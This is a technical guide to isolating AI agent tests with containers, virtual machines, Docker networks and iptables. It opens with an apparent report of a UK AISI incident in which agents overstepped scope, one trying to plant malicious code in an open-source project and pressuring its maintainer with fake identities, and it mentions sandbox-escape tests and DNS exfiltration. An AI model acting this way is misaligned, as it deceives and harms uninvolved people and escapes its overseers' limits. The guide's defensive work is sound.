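UK AISI's experience shows what can happen when a lab gets one axis wrong. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which agents practise hacking, using seven models and 122 runs in total. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of its systems, but UK AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet. As a trusted testing partner, it can also switch off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking requests, and it had done so for these runs.

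In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer whose approval it needed. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, UK AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

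Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often a model would overstep on its own, because the runs affected one another. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-5.6 Sol had reused access tokens left by another agent. Starting each run in a clean sandbox didn't keep the runs separate, because the agents could leave things for one another on the public internet.

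UK AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models, and then searched the records of all 122 runs. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation itself.

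No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. The host isolation worked, but strengthening it would have made no difference because the agents reached other people's systems through a connection they were allowed to use.

UK AISI gives several reasons why the agents overstepped. They were pursuing a hard goal and kept looking for ways to reach it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone or restricted how they could use the internet, because that hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. UK AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as capabilities grew.

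The network decision matters most here. Better instructions might have made the behaviour less likely, but a closed network would have prevented all 19 actions whatever the agents were trying to do. UK AISI reports mixed evidence on how far the agents understood that their targets were real, but a lab can decide what an agent can connect to without resolving that question.

UK AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges; its other evaluations already had them. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and it planned an independent review by METR. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI said it would review its own procedures for outside testing after UK AISI and Irregular, a private testing firm, both told it about incidents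 involving OpenAI's models.

### Whether realism justifies internet access

UK AISI opened the network because a human attacker can look things up, download tools and use online services. If an agent can't, the test may underestimate what the model could do for an attacker, and a government might then treat a dangerous model as safe. Switching off the developers' filters serves the same purpose. Other evaluations need outside services because of what they test, such as how an agent responds to hostile content on the web.

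A sealed environment may also look artificial. In a separate experiment, UK AISI found that an agent could infer that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from information it had about the institute's work. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use, which weakens any conclusion about how it would act after release.

But the people an agent reaches over the internet never agreed to take part in the test. The open-source maintainer had to deal with a deceptive campaign so that someone else could measure a model. Internet access can also make the measurement less accurate. When one agent uses accounts that another left behind, its result no longer shows what it could have done alone. An agent with access to outside services may also include sensitive information in its requests, either in response to a hidden instruction or through its own reasoning.

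A lab can get much of the benefit without the open internet. UK AISI granted access partly so that agents could download the tools they needed, and a lab can provide those through a local copy of a software repository. It can also build imitation websites and services for the agent to use. These substitutes are weakest when the test measures how well an agent searches for something the test's designers didn't anticipate. That may sometimes justify a wider connection for a well-staffed institute studying the most dangerous capabilities, with someone watching the run and able to stop it.

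UK AISI still allows internet access, which used to be standard in its cyber tests, but now requires staff to justify each grant. This is reasonable, provided staff specify what the agent needs to reach and why a substitute won't do. Citing "realism" alone shouldn't be enough, because it would justify opening the network for almost any test.

The testers have no such reason with the shop's assistant, which answers questions about orders from a file and doesn't need to browse the web when customers use it. If the shop later lets it track parcels, the testers can write a small imitation of the courier's website and put it on a closed network with the sandbox. They can then make the site return a delivery note containing a hidden instruction, which they couldn't properly do with the real courier.

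## Separating the test from the host: containers and virtual machines

The refund assistant writes Python, and the testers want any mistake or attack in that code to stay inside the sandbox. Containers and virtual machines (VMs) isolate the code in different ways, and a lab can run one inside the other.

### How a container isolates a program

A program in a container is an ordinary process on the host that runs under extra restrictions. When somebody starts a container, Docker passes the job to a smaller program called runc, which asks the kernel to apply them. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, list the main kernel features that containers rely on:

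- **Namespaces** limit what a process can see. The refund assistant's Python sees the files in its image and its own processes, but not the testers' home folders or their browser. It can have its own network connection or none at all.
- **Control groups** limit how much it can use. Without them, a loop that keeps adding to a list could fill the workstation's memory and crash the inference server.
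- **Capabilities** divide the powers of root, the Linux administrator, into about 40 pieces, and Docker gives a container's root user only some of them. One that it withholds, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, is the one that most container escapes need, according to METR.
- **System-call filters**, known as seccomp, limit which requests, or system calls, a process can make to the kernel. Docker's default filter rejects calls that ordinary programs rarely need.

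The same kernel that runs the rest of the workstation enforces all four restrictions. If it mishandles a call that the filter allows, a program may get around the other restrictions. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the kernel version visible inside a runc container was the same as the host's. Any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger therefore threatens the container too, until somebody patches the host.

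Old flaws remain dangerous. iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in June 2026 of attacks using CVE-2022-0492, a Linux flaw published four years earlier. (A CVE number identifies a publicly listed vulnerability.) The flaw was in control groups, one of the features meant to contain the program.

### What gVisor and virtual machines add

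gVisor puts a second, simulated kernel between the container and the real one. This simulated kernel is an ordinary program that answers the container's system calls itself and makes a narrower set of calls to the host. An attack written for a flaw in Linux therefore meets gVisor's own code instead. METR warns that a gVisor sandbox can look less secure than a normal container from the inside, because some interfaces that Docker locks appear open. They are imitations, and writing to them doesn't affect the host.

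The processor's virtualization features stop a VM's kernel from accessing the host's memory. On Linux, a part of the host's kernel called KVM controls those features. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, supplies the VM's disk and network card. Code that takes over the VM's kernel still has to exploit a flaw in the monitor or in KVM to reach the host.

A full VM imitates an ordinary computer and can run almost any operating system. A microVM leaves out most of the imitated hardware so it starts faster. Amazon uses Firecracker, a microVM monitor, to run customers' code in its Lambda and Fargate services, according to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026). Kata Containers runs an ordinary container image inside a small VM.

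Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much of the host's kernel each design uses. They ran the same short Python job 100 times in each of five products and counted the distinct system calls that reached the host. The count was 62 for the runc container, 41 for gVisor, 13 for Firecracker and 8 for Cloud Hypervisor, another microVM monitor.

A low count doesn't guarantee a safe product. The same study checked 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited. Code could reach five of them from the gVisor sandbox and seven from the Firecracker product. The Cloud Hypervisor product exposed 12, one more than the runc container, partly because it let programs inside the VM use virtualization themselves. An attacker who can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, especially when the feature is in the VM's own kernel. The runc container also ran without a system-call filter, so its figure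 is a poor guide to a container with Docker's normal settings.

VMs have had escapes too. Moore and Zenla point out that KVM is part of the host's Linux kernel, and they cite published attacks on Kata and Firecracker that made the host's kernel do work on the VM's behalf. Both work for Edera, which makes a competing product with a different design, but they are right about KVM.

### What the extra isolation costs

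Moore and Zenla timed each system on one eight-core server, ran each test five times and averaged the results. The start-up figures cover the time from the command to a running container, with the image already downloaded.

| System | Start-up time | Processor test, events per second |
|---|---|---|
| Docker with runc | 0.57 s | 368 |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1.91 s | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2.42 s | 184 |

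Firecracker probably scored low on the processor test because the software connecting it to the container system made poor use of its four assigned processors. Plain calculations ran at the same speed in the other three systems, but programs that make many system calls can run much more slowly in gVisor. In a web-server test of 10,000 requests, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker took 15.

*Nanvix* (2026) gives shorter start-up times because it instead measures the wait for a first reply from a tiny web server, over 1,000 runs. The median was 1.06 seconds for Firecracker and 0.16 seconds for gVisor. Restoring Firecracker from a snapshot, a saved copy of a VM that has already started, cut the wait to 0.07 seconds. The often-quoted figure of 125 milliseconds comes from Firecracker's specification, and Docker cautions that it doesn't apply to other microVMs.

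Each VM also needs memory for its own kernel. When *Nanvix* replayed a record of real cloud traffic at about 43 requests per second, the Firecracker VMs used up to 2.2 GB of memory in total, or 0.4 GB when started from a snapshot. This matters to a cloud company that runs thousands of VMs, but much less to two people who run only one or two VMs.

If the testers start a fresh sandbox for each of their 1,000 local conversations, Kata would add about 1.3 seconds to each start, or 22 minutes in total, which is negligible in an overnight run. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's Red Team, likewise says that the overhead of virtualization is often modest compared with that of model calls. It recommends a separate kernel for all agent tools and treats gVisor as an intermediate measure.

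The work of setting up a VM is a better reason for a small lab to start with a container. Compatibility can also be a problem. In METR's Hawk, Kata sandboxes can't run 32-bit programs, and the host terminates a VM that exceeds its memory limit. Monitoring can slow a sandbox more than virtualization does. When Hawk waits to record every program that starts in a Kata VM, a loop can start about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 without the wait.

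### A hardened container for the refund assistant

The testers first build an image that contains Python and the file of invented orders. The following command starts a container from it:

```bash
docker run -d --rm --init --name refund-sandbox \
  --network none \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges=true \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m \
  --workdir /tmp \
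  --memory 1g --memory-swap 1g \
  --cpus 2 --pids-limit 128 \
  refund-image:1 sleep infinity
```

`-d` runs the container in the background, `--rm` deletes it when it stops, and `--name` gives it a name for later commands. `--init` adds a small first process that cleans up after finished programs. `sleep infinity` keeps the container from exiting while the runner sends it Python code. `--network none` removes the container's network connection.

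**User and privileges.** `--user` runs the code under a numbered account instead of root. In a standard Docker installation, a user number identifies the same user inside and outside the container, so the testers should choose one that no account on the workstation uses. `--cap-drop ALL` removes every capability. `no-new-privileges` stops a program from gaining privileges when it starts another one, so the code can't use a tool such as `sudo` to become root.

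**Files.** `--read-only` prevents changes to the image's files, including Python itself and the order records. Most programs need to write something, so `--tmpfs` provides a 64 MB temporary folder in memory, which disappears when the container stops. `--workdir` starts the program in that folder.

`--memory` limits the container to 1 GB of memory, and giving `--memory-swap` the same value stops it from using disk space as extra memory. `--cpus` limits it to the equivalent of two processors. `--pids-limit` caps the number of processes, so code that keeps starting copies of itself soon fails.

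A memory limit of one gigabyte per container should be generous. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), an agent's container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. But *ParaCell* (2026) sampled a coding agent's memory every second and found that demand rose and fell in sudden bursts. A limit close to the average would crash some runs, and testers might mistake a crash for an attack the assistant resisted.

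Docker has no option here for a time limit. The runner must set one and delete the container if the code doesn't finish.

The options left out of the command matter just as much. There is no `-v` or `--mount`, so the container has no access to host folders, and no `-e`, so the testers can't pass an API key into it by accident. There is no `--privileged`, which would restore the capabilities, turn off the system-call filter and expose the host's devices. The command also doesn't share the Docker socket, the file programs use to control Docker. Code in the sandbox could use that file to start a new container with access to the workstation's whole disk. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that models in its SandboxEscapeBench tests frequently escaped containers with common configuration mistakes like these.

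Inspect starts its own containers, so the testers should use this command to check the settings by hand and then copy them into the `compose.yaml` file that Inspect reads:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    build: .
    command: sleep infinity
    init: true
    network_mode: none
    user: "10001:10001"
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges=true"]
    read_only: true
    tmpfs: ["/tmp:size=64m"]
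    working_dir: /tmp
    mem_limit: 1g
    memswap_limit: 1g
    cpus: 2
    pids_limit: 128
```

These settings are stricter than Hawk's. Even at its "strict" level, Hawk lets an agent run as root with six capabilities and write to the image's files, because most existing tasks were written to run that way. METR warns that either a non-root user or read-only files can make every run fail if the task wasn't built for them. The testers are building their own image, so they can use both restrictions, provided their trial refund still works.

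gVisor is an easy addition. After installing it, the testers add `--runtime runsc` to the command, or `runtime: runsc` to the file, and the same image runs on gVisor's simulated kernel. This protects against many kernel flaws without a VM to maintain.

### Rootless Docker

Anyone who controls Docker effectively controls the host, because Docker normally runs as root. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents another tool for confining agents' code, describes this "rootful" setup as common. In rootless mode, Docker and its containers run under an ordinary user's account. Root inside such a container has no administrator rights outside it, and a program that escapes gets only that user's rights.

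In the testers' layout, rootless Docker runs under one tester's own account. Code that escaped the container couldn't replace the operating system, but it could read the API key and delete that tester's files. Rootless Docker helps more if it runs under a separate account that owns nothing valuable.

Rootless mode also has drawbacks. It depends on user namespaces, which let ordinary users create isolated environments where they have root privileges, and attackers have repeatedly exploited flaws in that part of the kernel. On older systems, Docker in rootless mode may ignore limits on memory, processor use and the number of processes, so the testers should check these limits by running a program that tries to exceed them. Rootless mode adds a useful layer of protection, but the container still shares the host's kernel.

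### A container inside a virtual machine

Testers need a VM when they prompt the assistant to attack its surroundings. They can create one with KVM and a desktop manager such as virt-manager, give it four processors and 8 GB of memory, and install Linux and Docker in it. Proxmox can also run the VM, but it normally needs a whole computer to itself, so it suits a spare machine better than a workstation in daily use.

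Inspect and the API key stay on the workstation. Inspect starts its containers with Docker's command-line program, which can control a copy of Docker on another machine through SSH, an encrypted remote login. The testers set `DOCKER_HOST` to the VM's SSH address before they launch Inspect, so the hardened container starts inside the VM. Code that escapes the container reaches a nearly empty Linux system with no API key. The testers should keep shared folders and the shared clipboard turned off, because they would reconnect the VM to the workstation.

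This arrangement adds little time to each test, because the VM boots once and each conversation gets a fresh container in about half a second. Once it works, testers have little reason to go back to running containers directly on the workstation, even for tests that don't strictly need a VM.

Deleting a container doesn't undo damage to the VM around it, so the testers also use the VM software to take a snapshot. Before taking it, they install and update everything, check that a refund works and shut the VM down. After each batch of attacks, they copy out the results they need and restore the snapshot. If they suspect that code has left its container, they restore the snapshot immediately and either discard the changed disk or keep a copy for study.

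Shutting down a VM before taking a snapshot keeps the contents of its memory out of the snapshot. If the VM is saved while running, programs restored from the snapshot may repeat the same "random" numbers, and any password in memory comes back as well. Restoring an old snapshot also brings back security flaws that have since been fixed, so the testers should install updates and take a new snapshot regularly. NVIDIA suggests either using a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding sandboxes on a schedule, for example every week for VMs, because long-lived sandboxes accumulate secrets and leftover code.

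### Docker Sandboxes

Docker also makes Docker Sandboxes, a separate product for running coding agents with the `sbx` command. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each sandbox is a microVM with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker, so an agent can build and start containers without access to the host's Docker. Local use is free, although Prasakis notes that the product isn't open source.

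A sandbox can give an agent one of three levels of access to a project. With a direct mount, the agent can change the files on the host, including scripts that run automatically when a developer saves work or opens the project. In clone mode, it changes a private copy but can still read everything in the original folder, including files that hold passwords. In a "mountless" sandbox, it gets no project folder.

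`sbx run` shares the current folder with the sandbox by default, which is convenient for programming but dangerous for red teaming. By default, it also lets programs in the sandbox use the owner's SSH keys to log in to other machines, although they can't copy the keys. Testers should create a mountless sandbox, which shares no folders, and turn off SSH forwarding.

Docker Sandboxes suits a test of a finished coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, that normally runs on a developer's computer. It is less convenient for the refund assistant because Inspect's two built-in sandbox types are "local" and "docker", so the testers would need an extension or their own code to connect Inspect to Docker Sandboxes. An ordinary VM with Docker inside gives them the same kind of boundary using software that Inspect already supports.

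### Where to put the graphics card

The workstation has one graphics card, and the local model needs it. Giving the sandbox access to the card as well would weaken the isolation. A container uses an NVIDIA card through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes the card's device files and driver libraries available inside the container. Code in the container can then send requests directly to a large, complex driver in the host's kernel.

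According to METR, none of Hawk's hardened runtimes supports graphics card passthrough. Hawk rejects a strict task that requests a graphics card unless the user makes an explicit exception, in which case it runs that part of the task in an ordinary container. METR advises compensating for the weaker isolation by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely or requiring human approval, or else using a dedicated machine.

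A VM can take over a whole GPU, but then nothing else can use it. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental version of this for Docker Sandboxes. It requires a GPU that the host isn't using, so testers with only one would have to shut down the model to give the GPU to the assistant's Python.

The testers don't need to give the sandbox access to the graphics card, because the refund assistant adds up prices, which an ordinary processor does instantly. The card should stay with the inference server, outside the sandbox, and the runner can pass text between the two. If a later test does need a card in the sandbox, for example because an agent has to train a small model, the testers should buy a second card or rent a machine that holds nothing else.

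### Keeping the boundary patched

A well-configured container still depends on the software that creates it, such as runc. In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three flaws that could let a container break out to the host (Sarai, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, 2025). CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN774* (2025) lists the affected versions as those before 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. The attacks required a malicious image or build file, so building images only from trusted sources was much safer than running a stranger's.

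A less serious flaw in runc followed in June 2026. It let a malicious image make limited changes to the host's files. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, rated it low in severity and listed 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 as the fixed versions. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579*, attackers couldn't use the flaw through Docker, which adds its own protective layer. Other programs built on runc remained exposed.

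Updating Linux doesn't always bring in these fixes. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* lists the runc packages in two stable versions as vulnerable to the June flaw, although the testing version has the fix. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Ubuntu had decided not to add the November 2025 fixes to its runc package because it considered the changes too intrusive. Docker's packages included them. The testers should therefore install Docker from Docker's package source and compare the output of `runc --version` with the latest advisory.

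The NVIDIA Container Toolkit has had similar problems. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) covers a flaw, published in July 2025, in versions up to 1.17.7. Another flaw, CVE-2026-24260, followed a year later and could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5 out of 10, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.0 as the last affected version and 1.19.1 as the fix. Testers who run the inference server directly on the workstation don't need the toolkit. Those who run it in a container should keep the toolkit up to date and never give the agent's sandbox access to the card.

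VM products need updates too. *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (Security NEXT, 2026, in Japanese) reports two flaws in Docker Sandboxes that let a malicious program inside reach past the shared folder. One was critical and affected only macOS, and the other was high-severity. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0 on 7 September 2026, and advised people who couldn't update to use clone mode and add no writable host folders. Among the products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied, one had shipped the same version of Firecracker for 399 days. They also warn against trusting a product because it has no published flaws, because nobody may have looked for any.

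Testers can set aside half an hour before each series of tests to update the host's kernel, Docker, the VM software and the VM itself, and then take a new snapshot. They should record the versions in the log, because an update can change how a test behaves.

### Which boundary suits which test

| Test | Boundary | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only prompts | None beyond an ordinary user account | Model server only |
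| Ordinary refunds with a small local model | Hardened container | Model server only |
| Attempts to extract customer data with a small local model | Hardened container, preferably with gVisor | Model server only |
| Prompts that invite attacks on the sandbox, or any agent test with a leading hosted model | Hardened container inside a VM, restored from a snapshot after each batch | Model server only, if the model is local |
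| A finished coding agent | Docker Sandbox without a host folder, or a VM | None |
| Hacking exercises | Full VMs on a separate machine | None |
| Agent code that must use a graphics card | VM with its own card, or a container on a dedicated machine | A second card |

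## Blocking network traffic with Docker networks and iptables

The refund assistant's sandbox needs no network unless the shop adds parcel tracking. If it does, the testers will connect the sandbox to their imitation of the courier's website. Docker offers several kinds of network for this, and most of them allow more traffic than a tester might expect.

### From no network to an ordinary bridge

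The testers' hardened container uses `--network none`. Docker's *None network driver* shows that such a container has only a loopback device, which programs inside it can use to communicate with one another. It has no route to the host, the local network or the internet.

Linux also has vsock, a type of connection that lets a host and its virtual machines exchange data without an ordinary network. Firewall rules don't apply to vsock, but Docker's default security profiles block it, which is a good reason to keep them on even in a container with no network. Docker closed a gap in that block for 32-bit programs in version 29.8.0, released in September 2026.

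If a tester leaves out the `--network` option, Docker connects the container to its default bridge, a software switch in the host's kernel. According to Docker's *Networking overview*, a container on this bridge can use the internet whenever the host can, without further setup.

An internal network falls between these two. The testers could create one with `docker network create --internal` and attach the sandbox and a second container that runs the imitation courier site. Docker gives containers on it no default route and drops traffic between it and other networks. But the host normally has an address on this network, called the gateway, and containers can connect to any host program that listens on that address or on all addresses. That includes Ollama, if one of the testers has opened it to the network.

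Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* describes a setting that closes this path. With the gateway mode `isolated`, the host has no address on the internal network. In Inspect's `compose.yaml`, the testers would remove `network_mode: none` and add these lines at the end:

```yaml
networks:
  default:
    internal: true
    driver_opts:
      com.docker.network.bridge.gateway_mode_ipv4: isolated
```

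Each test then gets its own network containing only the sandbox and the courier site. Docker allows containers to join more than one network, but neither of these should, because a container connected to both the internal network and the internet could pass traffic between them. Labs deliberately use this setup to create a proxy.

The third choice, an ordinary bridge, lets containers connect by default to one another, the host, the testers' local network and the internet. Testers who need this type of bridge have to add firewall rules to restrict that traffic.

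| Network | What the sandbox can connect to | What can connect to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | Nothing | Nothing |
| Internal | Containers on the same network; some host services | The same containers; the host |
| Internal, isolated gateway | Containers on the same network | The same containers |
| Ordinary bridge | The same containers, the host, the local network, the internet | The same containers; the host; other machines, if a port is published |

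Docker's `host`, `macvlan` and `ipvlan` network types don't belong in this kind of lab. A container with `host` networking shares the host's connection, while `macvlan` and `ipvlan` usually put the container directly on the local network. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* says that Docker creates no firewall rules for any of these three types.

### Networks for virtual machines

If the sandbox runs inside a VM, the VM needs its own network restrictions, because code that escaped from a container with no network could still use the VM's connection. libvirt, the software behind virt-manager, normally attaches a new VM to a network named "default", which gives it access to the internet and the local network.

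libvirt's "isolated" mode works much like an internal Docker network. VMs on it can connect to one another and to the host, but to nothing else. VirtualBox calls the same arrangement "host-only". The testers can create one in virt-manager or from this file:

```xml
<network>
  <name>lab-isolated</name>
  <bridge name='virbr-lab'/>
  <ip address='192.168.150.1' netmask='255.255.255.0'/>
</network>
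```

The network is isolated because it has no `<forward>` element. Removing the `<ip>` line as well would take away the host's address and leave only the VMs on the network. The two testers have to keep that line because Inspect has to connect to the VM over SSH to control Docker there. They give the VM a fixed address, such as 192.168.150.10, because this file doesn't set up automatic addresses.

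keir.is-a.dev's *Building a Lab Nobody Can See* (2025) describes a hacking lab on a host-only libvirt network with no route out. The vulnerable machines could communicate with one another and with the machine used to attack them. This arrangement suits hacking exercises, but the testers shouldn't treat the host as unreachable. A VM on an isolated network can still try every service that the workstation offers on its side of the network.

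An isolated VM can't download updates. The testers can move it to the "default" network for maintenance, but they should move it back before taking the clean snapshot. Otherwise, restoring the snapshot may also restore the open connection.

### How a packet leaves a container

Linux groups its firewall rules into ordered lists called chains. The kernel checks each packet against the rules in a chain from top to bottom until one determines what happens to it. The `iptables` command edits these chains for IPv4 traffic. Rules in its "filter" table control whether packets may pass, and rules in its "nat" table rewrite their addresses.

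Suppose a sandbox on a bridge named `lab0` has the address 172.30.0.2, and its code tries to open a web page at 203.0.113.10:

1. The container has no direct connection to that address, so it sends the packet to its gateway, 172.30.0.1, which is the host's address on the bridge.
2. The host's kernel sees that the packet is for another machine. It sends the packet through the FORWARD chain, which handles traffic that passes through the host. A packet for the host itself would go to the INPUT chain instead.
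3. FORWARD passes the packet to a chain called DOCKER-USER, which is for the owner's own rules. If no rule there accepts or drops it, the packet continues.
4. In the next chain, DOCKER-FORWARD, Docker accepts packets that belong to an existing connection and sends others through further chains, such as DOCKER-BRIDGE and DOCKER-INTERNAL. On an ordinary bridge, Docker accepts a new outgoing connection.
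5. The nat table replaces the sandbox's address with the host's. This is called masquerading, and it means that the web server sees only the workstation.
6. The server replies to the workstation. The kernel remembers the connection, restores the sandbox's address and sends the reply through FORWARD in the other direction.

Docker documents these chains for the current version. Older guides also mention two chains with names beginning DOCKER-ISOLATION-STAGE, which Docker removed in version 29. The listing in the forum thread *Understanding iptables rules added by docker* also comes from an older version, but it shows the permissive rule, which accepts any traffic going from the bridge to somewhere else.

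This order is why a tester's own rules belong in DOCKER-USER. If they append a rule to the end of FORWARD, Docker's rules will have accepted the packet before the kernel reaches the new rule. Docker also manages its other chains and may replace any changes made to them. According to comments in Debian's published copy of Docker's *firewall_linux.go*, Docker leaves existing rules in DOCKER-USER alone, even when its background service restarts.

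### A rule set for one permitted connection

Suppose the second tester wants to run the imitation courier site on a laptop, at 192.168.1.50 and port 8080, to change its pages during the tests. The sandbox then needs a connection to one address and port outside the workstation. The testers create a bridge for it:

```bash
docker network create \
  --subnet 172.30.0.0/24 \
  -o com.docker.network.bridge.name=lab0 \
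  -o com.docker.network.bridge.enable_icc=false \
  lab-net
```

Without a fixed bridge name, Docker generates a name beginning with `br-` for each new network, so a rule written for the old name would stop matching after somebody recreated the network. The `enable_icc` setting stops containers on the bridge from connecting to one another. Several tests may share this bridge at once, and UK AISI's incident in July showed how agents in separate runs can affect each other's results.

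Next come the rules, which the testers enter before starting any container on the bridge:

```bash
sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -o lab0 -j DROP
sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -i lab0 -j DROP
sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -i lab0 -p tcp \
  -d 192.168.1.50 --dport 8080 -j ACCEPT
sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -o lab0 \
  -m conntrack --ctstate RELATED,ESTABLISHED -j ACCEPT
```

In these commands, `-i lab0` matches packets coming from the sandbox's bridge and `-o lab0` matches packets going to it. `-I` inserts each rule at the top of the chain and pushes the earlier ones down. The last rule entered is therefore the first one the kernel checks, and the final order is:

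1. Accept replies to connections that already exist.
2. Accept packets from the sandbox to the laptop's port 8080.
3. Drop everything else from the sandbox.
4. Drop everything else going to the sandbox.

If the testers typed the commands in this reading order, the drop rules would end up at the top and block the laptop too. Appending the rules with `-A` doesn't solve this on older versions of Docker, which end DOCKER-USER with a rule that sends every packet onward, so the kernel never gets to anything below it. Entering the drop rules first also means that a typing error in a later command leaves the sandbox with too little access rather than too much.

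The rule that accepts replies applies only to packets going to the sandbox. Docker's example accepts packets of an existing connection in both directions, which would let a connection the sandbox opened before the rules were in place continue indefinitely. With the narrower rule, the sandbox's next packet on that connection is dropped.

A dropped packet gets no answer, so Python may wait a long time before it reports a failure. If the third rule uses `-j REJECT` instead of `-j DROP`, the firewall returns an error immediately. This saves time when an agent tries many addresses, but it also makes the firewall more obvious to the agent.

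The kernel may already have changed a packet's destination before the packet reaches DOCKER-USER. If the testers publish a container's port 80 as port 8080 on the workstation, a rule in this chain has to match port 80 and the container's address. Docker suggests the `--ctorigdst` and `--ctorigdstport` options to match the original address and port, but warns that they may slow traffic.

To use the bridge, the testers replace `network_mode: none` in `compose.yaml` with a reference to `lab-net` and mark that network as `external` so that Docker Compose uses the existing one. The iptables rules work well for a laptop with a fixed address. They work poorly for allowing a public website, because its address may change or be shared with hundreds of other sites. A proxy can check the site's name instead.

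### Why ufw doesn't protect published ports

Ubuntu and Debian offer a simpler firewall tool called ufw (Uncomplicated Firewall). Docker can open a machine to incoming connections that ufw is set to refuse, without changing ufw's settings, which many people don't expect.

For example, a tester runs Ollama in a container and publishes its port with `-p 11434:11434`. When a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network connects to that port on the workstation, Docker's rule in the nat table changes the packet's destination to the container's address. The kernel then forwards the packet to the container through the FORWARD chain. The ufw rule meant to block it is in the INPUT chain, so it is never applied.

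Outgoing traffic has the same problem. A ufw rule that blocks outgoing connections sits in the OUTPUT chain, which handles packets from the host's own programs. The sandbox's packets don't pass through OUTPUT either, so they can leave the workstation even when ufw appears to block all outgoing traffic.

If only local programs need the server, the safest fix is to publish its port on the loopback address with `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`. Without an address, Docker publishes the port on all of the host's addresses. In Docker versions before 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network could still connect to a port published on the loopback address.

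If another machine needs the port, a rule in DOCKER-USER can admit only that machine's address, but IPv6 connections can bypass the rule. When a tester publishes a port without naming a host address, Docker by default also accepts IPv6 connections. A helper program on the host passes them to the container over IPv4, so the incoming connections don't go through FORWARD. Naming an IPv4 host address in the `-p` option avoids the problem.

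### Traffic from the sandbox to the host

The rules in DOCKER-USER don't apply to packets addressed to the workstation, which the kernel sends to the INPUT chain instead. Code in the sandbox can send such packets to the gateway address, 172.30.0.1, or to the workstation's address on the local network. Any host program that listens on all addresses, such as an SSH server, a notebook server or the inference server, could answer. Programs that listen only on 127.0.0.1 are normally safe because the container has its own loopback device.

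Two more rules close this path while letting the host receive replies from the sandbox:

```bash
sudo iptables -I INPUT -i lab0 -j DROP
sudo iptables -I INPUT -i lab0 \
  -m conntrack --ctstate RELATED,ESTABLISHED -j ACCEPT
```

A workstation that already uses ufw to refuse incoming connections may be protected here, since ufw does control INPUT. But an exception made for another purpose, such as letting the laptop use the inference server, may also let the sandbox in. The VM's bridge, `virbr-lab`, needs the same two rules. The reply rule lets Inspect keep connecting to the VM through SSH, but the VM can't open a connection to the workstation.

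If the testers put an ordinary bridge inside the VM, they also have to set its rules there, and code that gained administrator rights in the VM could delete those rules. The isolated libvirt network and the rules on the workstation would still apply, so it is better to put the most important restrictions outside the VM. In that layout, the imitation courier site should also run in the VM, because an isolated VM can't connect to the laptop.

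### Rootless Docker and the host's rules

Host firewall rules for `lab0` don't affect container traffic in rootless Docker. Rootless Docker keeps its bridges in a separate network namespace that belongs to an ordinary user, and container traffic leaves through a program running under that user's account. The host's firewall therefore treats it like traffic from any other program, such as a browser.

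Rootless networking is also changing quickly. Docker 29.5.0 introduced a new default driver for it in May 2026. In September, version 29.8.0 fixed a bug that made another driver ignore an option meant to keep containers from reaching services on the host's loopback address. For testers who use rootless Docker, `--network none` or an internal network are better choices. If they need filtered access to outside networks, ordinary Docker inside a VM is easier to control.

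### Lookups through Docker's DNS service

Before a program can connect to a website by name, it queries a DNS server for the site's address. An attacker can use these queries to carry data. If a program looks up `jane-smith.evil.example`, the query eventually reaches the DNS server for `evil.example`, and whoever runs that server learns a customer's name without any direct connection to the sandbox. A name can contain about 250 characters, so a short loop could send out the whole order file in pieces.

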